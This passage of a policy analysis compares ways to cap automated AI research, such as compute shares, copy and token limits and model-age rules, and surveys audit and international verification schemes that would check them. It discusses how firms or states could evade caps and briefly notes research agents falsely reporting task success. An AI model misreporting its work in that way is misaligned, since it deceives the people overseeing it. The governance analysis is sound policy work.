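| Capability of the model | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Age of the model | Fails | Partly | For nine months | Fails |

Running every copy ten times faster takes at least ten times the compute, so a limit on compute prevents it, but a limit on the number of copies doesn't. Suppose the regulator cuts the million research agents to 100,000. The developer can serve fewer agents in each batch and run each at 500 tokens a second instead of 50. The developer would lose very little from this 90% cut, because the same chips would still produce 50 million tokens a second, apart from what the smaller batches waste, and each task would finish in a tenth of the time.

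The earlier estimate that such a cut more than halves the pace of progress assumed that copies keep running at the same speed. Because a developer could otherwise speed them up, the estimate holds only if they already run as fast as its hardware allows, perhaps 600 tokens a second.

It is also unclear what counts as one copy. An agent that switches between ten projects does the work of several but is a single running instance. Another may start ten helpers and close them a few minutes later.

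Any limit on compute becomes less effective as models need less compute to run, because the same allowance supports more agents. If efficiency doubles every six months, the rate Forethought uses, a developer that lost three-quarters of its research compute could run its original number of agents again after a year. This would probably take longer, because the cap would slow some of the research that makes models more efficient.

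A cap on copies looks better here, since the permitted number stays the same however little compute each copy needs. But the developer can use the saved compute to run the copies faster. A million copies that need a tenth as much compute per token can run ten times as fast on the same chips. Extra chips can also add speed. A regulator could prevent both by limiting the total number of tokens that research agents write in a day. That limit would hold against faster copies, more efficient models and bigger fleets. It would give the developer a reason to design models with longer tokens, though, so the regulator would have to define the unit carefully.

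Under an age rule, whether the nine-month wait applies to a cheaper model depends on how it became cheaper. A smaller model newly trained to imitate a larger one is a new model, so the wait applies. Better software for running an old model leaves its weights unchanged, so the developer can use the savings at once. Developers can also immediately use better tools around an old model, such as a program that divides a project among many agents. The rule also needs to specify whether giving an old model a little more training restarts the wait. If so, developers can't improve a research model without losing it for nine months. Otherwise, they can keep an old model's date while changing nearly everything else about it.

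Suppose a new model needs one attempt to finish a task that took the old model ten, and uses the same compute per token. The developer can do ten times as much research without breaking any limit on compute, copies or thinking. If the new model uses three times as much compute per token, a compute limit reduces the gain to about 3.3 times, while a limit on copies still allows the full tenfold gain. Only a rule about the models themselves addresses gains from better models. A fixed capability ceiling keeps the stronger model out of research permanently, and an age rule does so for nine months.

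Under the age rule, no new model could be used in the research until nine months after its training ended. This delay would apply to every generation of models, so the generation time in Ord's analysis of the feedback loop could never fall below nine months, even with faster training runs and more capable researchers. Gains that don't require a new model could still feed back into the research sooner.

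### A share of a growing fleet

A limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research fails because the company can add more chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that auditors verify how companies use their chips, gives an example in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. This cuts the compute used for that research by 70% only while the company has the same number of chips.

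Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If the company's capacity grew at the same rate, it would rise from 100 units to 330 in a year. Twenty per cent of that is 66 units, the amount capabilities research used before the cap.

| Time since the cap began | Whole fleet | Research with no cap (66%) | Research under a 20% share | Research under a fixed limit of 20 units |
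|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 66 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 year | 330 | 218 | 66 | 20 |
| 2 years | 1,089 | 719 | 218 | 20 |

The growth figure of 3.3 covers the whole world's chips. Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly sales, and chips can take months to come into use after they are sold. A single developer's computing power may grow faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. At OpenAI's rate, growth would offset the cut in about ten months.

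Growth in world capacity may also have slowed. According to a newer Epoch AI figure, quarterly additions to capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. A fleet growing 2.5-fold a year would make up for the cut in about 16 months.

Even a small share of a company's compute can be a lot. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is 85,000. Two years earlier, OpenAI's entire fleet was about 100,000. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% limit on compute for capabilities research, OpenAI would therefore have had nearly as much compute for that research at the end of 2025 as it had for everything two years earlier.

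In the table, the 20% share limit still always keeps research compute 70% below what it would be without a cap. The company therefore stays one year behind on research compute for as long as growth continues at the same rate. Progress may fall by less than 70%, because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

A fixed amount avoids the problem but becomes much stricter over time. The 20 units are 20% of the fleet at the start, 6% after one year and under 2% after two. Nobody can be sure in advance that this is the right amount of slowing. Choosing the amount for each company is also hard. If all companies get the same number of chips for research, a limit that restrains the largest may not affect a smaller rival. If each company gets a fraction of its current stock, the rule preserves today's ranking.

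A fixed limit leaves a company with compute that it could switch back to research if the limit ended. The AI Futures Project raises this danger for international agreements, where spare compute could fuel a very fast take-off if an agreement collapsed. A share limit also builds up a reserve, but a smaller one.

Regulators could instead start with a share and reduce it as the fleet grows. To keep research at 20 units, the share would have to fall to 6% within a year. The AI Futures Project would adjust its minimum shares according to how fast measured capabilities rise, which would also correct for cheaper and stronger models. But each adjustment would come only after the models had improved, so the adjustments could fall behind if progress accelerated quickly.

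### Why few proposals count copies

At the end of its post, the AI Futures Project lists things that a government could target to slow AI development, including compute shares, the supply of chips, the use of AI in research and the number of human researchers. Neither the number of copies nor the thinking budget is on the list. The project doesn't explain why, but the ease of trading copies for speed is reason enough to leave them out.

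Compute is easier to account for. Data-centre operators already know how many chips they have, and a chip-hour counts the same whether it goes to one fast agent or ten slow ones. A limit on research compute also works whether labour or experiments are the scarcer input, because it covers both.

The preference for shares over fixed amounts is probably political. Under a share limit, a company can keep buying chips and earning money from them, and its research budget can grow with its business. IFP's plan to move resources to customers is attractive for the same reason. IFP wants pacing to speed up the spread of existing AI, and contrasts this with proposals to ban data centres, which would block useful applications along with research.

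Rules on the age of models are appealing because they let a regulator ignore the number of copies and they address improvements in models that compute limits miss. But enforcing them still requires monitoring compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule by running forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

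No single limit in the comparison holds against all four changes. Combining a fixed amount of research compute with a capability ceiling on research models comes closest, since the fixed amount prevents growth through speed or extra chips and the ceiling keeps stronger models out. The AI Futures Project would instead choose between compute shares and a rule on research models, and says it hasn't evaluated limits on research models in as much depth as its other proposals. Even under the combined limits, developers could find ways to run permitted models with less compute. To keep the number of agents constant, a regulator would have to reduce the compute allowance as efficiency improved, and the companies have the best information about that improvement.

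## Telling research inference from customer inference

Any limit on a developer's research compute requires someone to work out which compute went into research. Suppose an engineer at a bank asks a coding agent why the program that trains the bank's fraud detector runs so slowly. At the same moment, a researcher at the company that built the agent asks it the same question about the program that will train the company's next model. The two requests can run on the same weights and chips, even in the same batch, but the bank's request is external inference and the researcher's is internal inference for capabilities research.

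An auditor can't tell a research request from a customer request by the arithmetic alone, and needs records of who asked, for what purpose, and what happened to the answer. Lifland says auditors must confirm that the company used the compute they can see in the way it claims, and that it has no compute they can't see. Even a perfect inventory of chips wouldn't show how the company used them.

Accountants already have a small version of this problem. A company that builds software for its own use may record some of the cost as an asset, but not all of it. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* points out that an engineer can use an AI tool in one session for work whose cost can be recorded as an asset and work whose cost can't, for instance by preparing a code change and then investigating a fault. The company therefore can't tell from the tool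 alone how to treat the cost.

### From a log to a published breakdown

Dean and Larsen propose a four-step method for sorting a company's compute. First, the company logs every workload in a database and measures it in GPU-hours, the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Each entry includes the type of chip, the time and other details that depend on the workload.

| Workload | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
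|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, any jobs or agents that the job started |
| External inference | Customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript if the company may keep it, whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the monitor | Model, number of tokens, transcript if the company may keep it, the workloads monitored |

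The links between entries matter most for an inference cap because they connect agents to experiments. If an agent writes a script and uses it to launch a training job, the entries for the agent and the job link to each other. An auditor who decides that the job was capabilities research can then count the agent's tokens as well.

In the second step, the company turns the log into shares of its total compute. It converts all its chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and the choice of conversion rate can change the result a lot. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 40,000 newer chips for customers. The newer chip does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and, with its better memory, generates text four times as fast. Research takes 50% of the compute if the company converts by arithmetic speed, and 38% if it converts by text generation speed. Dean and Larsen would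 have each company publish its conversion rates.

The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the entries into capabilities research and everything else. It also estimates how much compute was idle because the chips were spares, out of service or not yet in use. The result might look like this hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
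| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. Adding the 2% to the 64% gives 66%, the starting share in the earlier example of a company that cuts capabilities research to 20%. After that cut, customers get 51% of the compute, while safeguards and other research get 11% each.

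Dean and Larsen's example breakdown has no separate line for internal inference. It divides internal inference between capabilities research and other research, where it is mixed with experiments and training runs. A regulator could therefore use the breakdown to enforce a limit on capabilities research as a whole. To enforce a limit on research agents alone, the regulator would also need the company to report the internal inference in its log.

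The third step is to publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. The company would explain its method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate its error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that fall outside capabilities research, chosen at random and weighted by the compute they used.

A sample of 30 projects will probably reveal a large error in a single report, but a small one may take several. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities research, the chance of the sample including at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% belonged there, the chance would be 45% in one report and 97% over six reports, or about three months. But sampling helps only if readers can recognise capabilities research from a company's own description of it.

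Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports are punished. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and move to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. Executives could still lie, or staff could mislead them. But Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who is liable for the numbers to want them checked thoroughly.

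In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running agents that help with any of these. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give. Their wording is a little inconsistent, because they define other research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, so a project with a small but real effect could fit either category. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from compute that falls outside the definition.

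In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should persist when companies adjust or relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They say the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does, would pass all three. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

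In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They think it hardly matters how a rule treats activities that use very little compute. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, regulators could drop its exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. Larsen commented on a draft, so the similarity to his proposal isn't independent support for it.

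Counting doubtful work as capabilities research can hold back safety research. Suppose a safety team finds a way to make agents admit when they have failed at a task. This makes the agents less dangerous, but also more useful for AI research, because people spend less time uncovering false reports of success. Dean and Larsen would count the project as capabilities research. Under a 20% cap, it would compete for chips with the company's next model, and a company worried about its rivals would probably favour the model.

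The AI Futures Project would avoid the distinction by making companies publish their safety work. It also considers a second approach, which it calls competitive with the first. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities discoveries in its leading models. The government would adjust the share of compute that companies must devote to safety according to that gain. This would treat mixed projects more fairly than a yes-or-no rule, but auditors would have to predict the value of unfinished research.

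Anthropic reported that safety research took 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety research gets almost the same share in Dean and Larsen's example, where its 4% of all compute is about 6% of the 68% that goes to research. But Anthropic's category covers alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations. Some of that work probably also improves capabilities, so Dean and Larsen's definition could produce a lower figure for the same week. Anthropic also cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training large models, so a low share doesn't by itself show neglect.

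Evaluations are difficult to classify because a developer can use the same test for different purposes. A programming score can help it decide whether a model is safe to release, or which of ten training runs to continue. Dean and Larsen would sort evaluations by their effect on capabilities, so an auditor would have to find out how the company used the score, and often it will have used it for both purposes. Counting every ambiguous evaluation as capabilities research would protect the cap, but it would give companies a reason to test less. Reporting evaluation compute separately would at least show how much compute was in question.

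Dean and Larsen count the compute that produced a customer conversation towards capabilities research if the developer later trains on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. In their example, this applies to about a tenth of customer traffic. The developer may choose which conversations to train on months after it has published the compute breakdown for the period when they took place, so it would have to either correct old reports or count the compute when it uses the text.

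Compute is also a poor measure of how useful such text is for training. A few thousand conversations in which expert programmers correct an agent's mistakes may help a new model more than millions of requests for recipes, even though they take far less compute to produce. The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on training with customer data would remove the need to judge the text's usefulness, but it would also deny developers a way to improve their products.

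### Customers who do AI research

Customers can also use a model for AI research. A university group might have an agent write code for a new training method, or a start-up might run hundreds of agents to build its own model. Dean and Larsen's breakdown would count both as serving customers, because it classifies inference by who receives the answers, not by what they do with them.

This exemption would matter more under a cap. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get about half the compute after the cut, up from about a fifth. At a developer with a million H100-equivalents, customers would get roughly 500,000. If 1% of customer use were AI research, that research would use 5,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 50,000 copies in the earlier worked example, compared with Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents in August.

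Most of those copies would be working for customers. If the customers kept the results, the copies would do little for the developer's next model, and a cap meant to slow that developer would still work. But if the cap were meant to slow AI progress as a whole, it would leave out the research these copies do. Westover and Sheffield's argument that outside access spreads power is a reason to accept some of this research, especially when the customers are far behind the leading companies.

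The difficult cases are those where the results go back to a leading developer. To verify a rule that delays the internal use of new models, Lifland would have auditors check that models serving outsiders aren't doing AI research for the developer. They would also check that the developer isn't using another company's models for its own research. The second check needs information from both companies, because this research would look like ordinary customer use in the other company's log and wouldn't appear in the developer's. An auditor working with both companies, or separate auditors who can share records, could compare the two logs.

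Auditors would also need to look at what customers ask. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research from a model's activity "with some iteration". But some customers pay for a promise that the provider won't store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital might want this to protect patient records, and a start-up to protect its source code. Dean and Larsen's log would show the customer's account, the model, the time and the number of tokens for these requests, but no transcript.

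An auditor could still ask who the largest of these customers are and whether they have ties to the developer. The provider could also have a classifier label each request as it arrives and store only the label, but nobody could check later whether the label was right. The auditor could verify more only if the customer cooperated or the provider weakened its promise.

The proposed log also leaves out transcripts of internal inference when the developer chooses not to keep them. This exception is harder to defend, because an agent working for its own developer usually has no customer secrets to protect. A regulator could require developers to keep these transcripts without making them break their promise to customers.

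### Other measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. One is a breakdown of compute like Dean and Larsen's, but with separate lines for evaluations, experiments, internal inference, external use and each stage of training. It would show how much compute went to running agents, which Dean and Larsen's example doesn't. Two other indicators could help an auditor check a company's account of its compute.

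| Indicator | Sign of more automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Internal inference grows relative to external inference | More efficient models, changes in the market or in what investors want |
| Capital share of research spending | Compute makes up more of the research budget | Larger training runs, changes in chip prices, waste |
| Researchers' time | Researchers spend more time directing and reviewing AI | New company priorities |

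Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider the compute breakdown fairly feasible, because companies probably already track compute closely to manage costs and plan data centres. Someone still has to build the classifiers, perhaps one to label jobs on the company's chips and another to label the records of its internal agents. Companies also organise their research differently, so their categories might not match, and a cap covering several companies would need one set of definitions.

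The capital share is easier to calculate, since companies already record research spending for tax purposes. If a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff and other costs, its capital share is 75%. Moving $2 billion of that compute to customers would reduce the share to 50%. But the calculation relies on the same division between research and customer compute that the auditor is trying to check, so a mistake in that division would also make the capital share wrong.

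How researchers spend their time is a more independent check. Software would record the hours they spend writing code, running experiments, instructing agents and reviewing the agents' work. If a company reported a 70% fall in compute for capabilities research, but its researchers still spent as many hours directing agents on that research, an auditor would have reason to check the reported figure. Such software would raise privacy concerns among employees, and it can't record how much attention a task takes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also warn that companies, which would collect most of this information themselves, might understate automation to avoid government intervention.

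OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, doesn't require sorting workloads, because an assessor only has to test the model. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it a better basis for pacing than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly, despite almost three years of progress between them. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Perplexity could therefore supplement a compute breakdown but not replace it.

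IFP wants to restrict only automated research that is likely to pose severe risks, so it would need a finer classification than Dean and Larsen's. This narrower restriction would spare more harmless work. But an auditor who had identified a job as capabilities research would also have to judge whether it was dangerous, which leaves more room for dispute.

Proposals also differ on who should see a company's compute breakdown. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive because it reveals the company's resources and how productively it uses them. They suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry totals. Dean and Larsen want each company to publish its own breakdown so that competitors can see whether it is slowing down, which an industry total wouldn't show.

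In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think companies should publish information about research automation, and they consider the commercial and geopolitical worries manageable. But they oppose making publication a legal duty, and would reserve mandates for matters such as risk management and incident reports. One bill they describe, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to send the US Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The department would learn little from these summaries about how many agents were running. Voluntary publication could produce that information sooner, but a company breaking a cap would have an obvious reason to stop publishing.

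### How far auditors can see

Current arrangements for outside assessors suggest how an audit might work. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it planned to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their tasks would include monitoring measures such as the compute breakdown. So far the published breakdown covers a single week.

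On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can get access to source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. A compute auditor would want much of the same material, along with records of every job on the company's chips.

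Apollo's agreement also shows the limits of such access. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

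He is more sceptical about company reports in general. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and treats a separate policy as its real one. That is a bad sign for the legal channel that Dean and Larsen would use first. His criticism is about risk assessments, and GPU-hours are easier to verify than a judgement about catastrophe, but deciding whether a GPU-hour went into capabilities research is also partly a matter of judgement.

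Dean and Larsen argue that a real slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to get around it, and that their basic scheme couldn't verify compliance under such pressure. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. This is their own estimate for a system nobody has run yet, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, it matters more the stricter the cap is. A company under a 20% cap could be using 26% for capabilities research, or 1.3 times its allowance. Under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen use to estimate a delay of about a year, it could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% allowance, it could be using 11%, more than twice the limit.

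## Checking compliance between rivals

The audits described so far start from the company's own log, and a government can punish a company that falsifies it. It has no such power over a rival state, so it needs evidence it can check for itself. The rival won't want to provide that evidence if doing so would expose model weights, code or the requests of military users. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political difficulty of some agreements.

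In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task into checking the declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared ones, much as Lifland does for companies. How hard this is depends on who is being checked. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume a state that may spend billions of dollars on evasion. They expect companies under domestic regulation to be less capable of cheating than states, more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers.

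### Finding and counting chips

The simplest way to count chips needs no new technology. Each country declares its data centres and keeps a register of the chips in them. Inspectors visit, look for a random sample of serial numbers, and install cameras to check that no chips leave. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the site should hold 10,000 chips or a million.

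New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them but identified the facilities housing only 15%. (Chips that nobody has registered are a separate problem.)

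Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts that key. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips don't protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

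Even a complete count doesn't tell a rival how many copies are running, or whether the chips are running models at all.

### Limits on data flow

In large training runs, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every batch, the groups exchange gradients, the adjustments each group has calculated for every weight. Inference needs no such exchange, because each group answers its own requests and only text goes in and out. An agreement could therefore allow fast connections within a group and only very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check this with cameras and visits, without seeing code or weights.

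Scher and Thiergart calculate a possible limit for groups of 128 H100s, using published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The model has 405 billion weights, so a set of gradients at two bytes each takes up about 810 gigabytes. Each group sends and receives one set every 6.2 seconds.

| Activity of a group of 128 H100s | Data flow in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s |
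| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Inference, reading text | 85 KB/s |
| Inference, writing text | 17 KB/s |

The second row allows for research on training with slower connections, which Scher and Thiergart think could plausibly achieve that reduction. Under their limit, even this kind of training would take about 100 times as long. Loading the model would take about 75 days, so operators would need a fast mode for occasional use, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit might also rule out images and video. Scher and Thiergart offer the number as an illustration and say a real limit would require detailed talks with developers.

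A similar proposal, based on Google's traffic, would set the limit at about 100 KB/s per rack. Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, or 30,000 racks of 100. Its traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month, spread evenly over those racks, is 16 billion tokens per rack per month, or about 6,000 a second. At three to four bytes of text per token, an average rack handles about 20 KB/s, so the limit is about five times that average.

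But that average includes racks that were training models or idle, and a busy rack handles far more text. The rack in Epoch AI's Kimi K2.6 example generates about 400,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, the size that Scher and Thiergart assume, that is 850 KB/s going out and eight times as much, or 6.8 MB/s, coming in. A limit of 100 KB/s would reduce such a rack to a small fraction of its capacity unless the operator compressed the text heavily. Raising the limit to 6.8 MB/s would solve that problem but put the limit within a factor of two of the 13.1 MB/s in the table. Either limit could work for some models and racks, but neither is safe to write into a treaty yet.

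The more serious problem for an inference cap is that the limit would barely restrict research agents. In the earlier worked example, each H100-equivalent runs ten copies at 50 tokens a second each, so a rack of 100 runs 1,000 copies that together write 50,000 tokens a second. Even if every token left the rack, the traffic would be only 106 KB/s. A limit strict enough to cripple a large training run would therefore let nearly the whole automated workforce keep working.

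Small experiments could continue too. By Barnett's figures, a single group of 128 H100s running at peak speed could repeat the original transformer experiments in about six minutes, without exchanging data with other groups. Limits on data flow would also slow reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because much of reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which is inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that these limits may not slow training much if most of its compute shifts to generating data with models.

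### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Slow connections restrict what a data centre can do. Inspectors can check what it did by having a sample of its work rerun. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

1. Devices on the data centre's cables compute a short code, called a hash, from all the data that passes. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but the operator can't later substitute different data without changing the hash.
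2. The inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching data, together with the declared model, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
4. The neutral data centre confirms the hashes, runs the model on the same inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.
5. Both sides learn whether the results matched, and neither sees the underlying data.

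An honest operator can fail a naive version of this test. Computers round numbers at every step, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally the model then picks a different word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together, as the most common cause, because it affects how the chip arranges its additions. The paper reports that across thousands of queries to OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds, mismatches were sparse and concentrated at a few positions in the text.

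*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates this noise. A model normally chooses each token partly at random. If the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, an honest operator's output is almost fixed, and the inspector can compare each token with the prediction of a trusted copy. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version with four-bit weights. This is encouraging because a completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed one.

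Work from 2026 tries to reproduce the computation exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) examines how auditors could repeat a GPU's calculations on an ordinary processor, including the rounding errors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims for identical results without slowing the operator's service.

A matching sample proves that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors must therefore add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. This is difficult for inference because a rack's output varies widely. If a rack could write 400,000 tokens a second and its operator declares 50,000, the gap could come from few customers, very long contexts or undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list modelling expected chip use as an unsolved research problem.

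Electrical measurements could help rivals verify each other's compliance. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks an operator's declarations against the current its chips draw. It uses recordings of Nvidia H200 chips during training, inference and unrelated work, including training hidden inside declared inference.

Chips that inspectors can't account for matter more for an inference cap than for a limit on training. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of a million H100-equivalents. The other 50,000 could run 500,000 research agents. If these chips sit in separate racks with slow connections, training a large model across them would be difficult, but they could still run the agents, because agents in different racks can work on separate tasks and exchange only text.

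### What the inference is for

If all these checks succeed, a rival knows that a data centre runs a declared model and isn't taking part in a large training run. But a data centre full of automated researchers could pass them all. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips behave much the same when a model answers questions about sport as when it answers questions about cybersecurity. They see this as an advantage, because inspectors can recognise permitted inference without reading sensitive text, but it is the main weakness for an inference cap. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into categories, with one for auditing declared training runs but none for auditing the purpose of inference.

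The most direct remedy is to inspect the content. The neutral data centre already has the sampled text in readable form, so it could run a classifier that looks for AI research and report only the percentage of requests flagged. A random sample of 1,000 requests would measure a true share of 10% to within about two percentage points, if the classifier made no mistakes. But if 5% of requests were AI research, and the classifier recognised 90% of those and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, the reported share would be 7.4%. A country that had kept exactly to a 5% limit would appear to be almost 50% over it.

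The two sides could correct for known error rates, but first they would have to agree on a classifier and on what counts as capabilities research. They would also have to let the sample include requests from their armed forces and intelligence agencies, or exempt the data centres that handle those requests. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme with such users in mind, but they say someone still needs to work out a realistic plan for a neutral data centre that could keep politically sensitive data safe from everyone.

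Another remedy is to permit only approved models. Recomputation already shows which model produced an output, so checking that model against a list adds little work. This would be enough if every model on the list were too weak to be useful in AI research, but customers would then be limited to weak models too. The AI Futures Project's age rule avoids this by letting customers use newer models than researchers can, but inspectors then again need to know what each request is for.

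The approved models could instead be capable ones trained to refuse forbidden research. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of training models to follow international agreements as medium "but maybe very difficult", with a lead time of "1-100?" years. A model that refused all machine learning work would also refuse to help a bank with its fraud detector.

An agreement could also limit experiments without restricting the agents. Experiments would be legal only at a few closely monitored sites, and recomputation would confirm that all other data centres did nothing but inference. Inspectors would not need to know what the agents were working on. How much this would slow research depends on whether labour can replace experiments. In the earlier example, a 90% cut in experiment compute eliminated nearly all the gain from automation if labour and experiments are complements, but had little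 effect if they are substitutes. Many useful experiments are small, so the records of compute use at the inference sites would have to be very accurate.

A ceiling on all inference is the easiest limit to check. Inspectors count the chips that may run and confirm from the power supply that the rest are off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for a monitored site, since the operator can cut the power to every chip from one place. A permanent ceiling would be extremely expensive, though. If each chip runs ten copies, limiting a developer with a million H100-equivalents to 100,000 copies would mean switching off 99% of its chips, including nearly all those that serve customers. A ceiling of 400,000 chips would let the developer serve many more customers, but it would also allow 4 million copies.

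A laboratory's engineers can also reveal what hardware measurements can't, such as whether 10,000 agents are answering customers or designing the next model. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They consider the effectiveness of all three unclear. For whistleblower programmes, it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Automation makes whistleblowing less reliable, because fewer people need to know the secret when a laboratory leaves most of its research to agents.

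For rival states, limiting experiments looks more practical than reading each other's requests. It mostly requires proof that a site runs inference, which the technical methods are designed to provide. However, a limit on experiments would not be an inference cap, and it would do little if labour can replace experiments. Companies under one government could accept inspection of content more easily, because the inspector would be their own regulator.

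### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible each method was and how long it would take to prepare.

| Method | Feasibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Data-flow limits | High | Under 1 year in one place, under 2 in another |
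| Comparing chip measurements with those of approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Recomputing part of the declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processors beside or inside the chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

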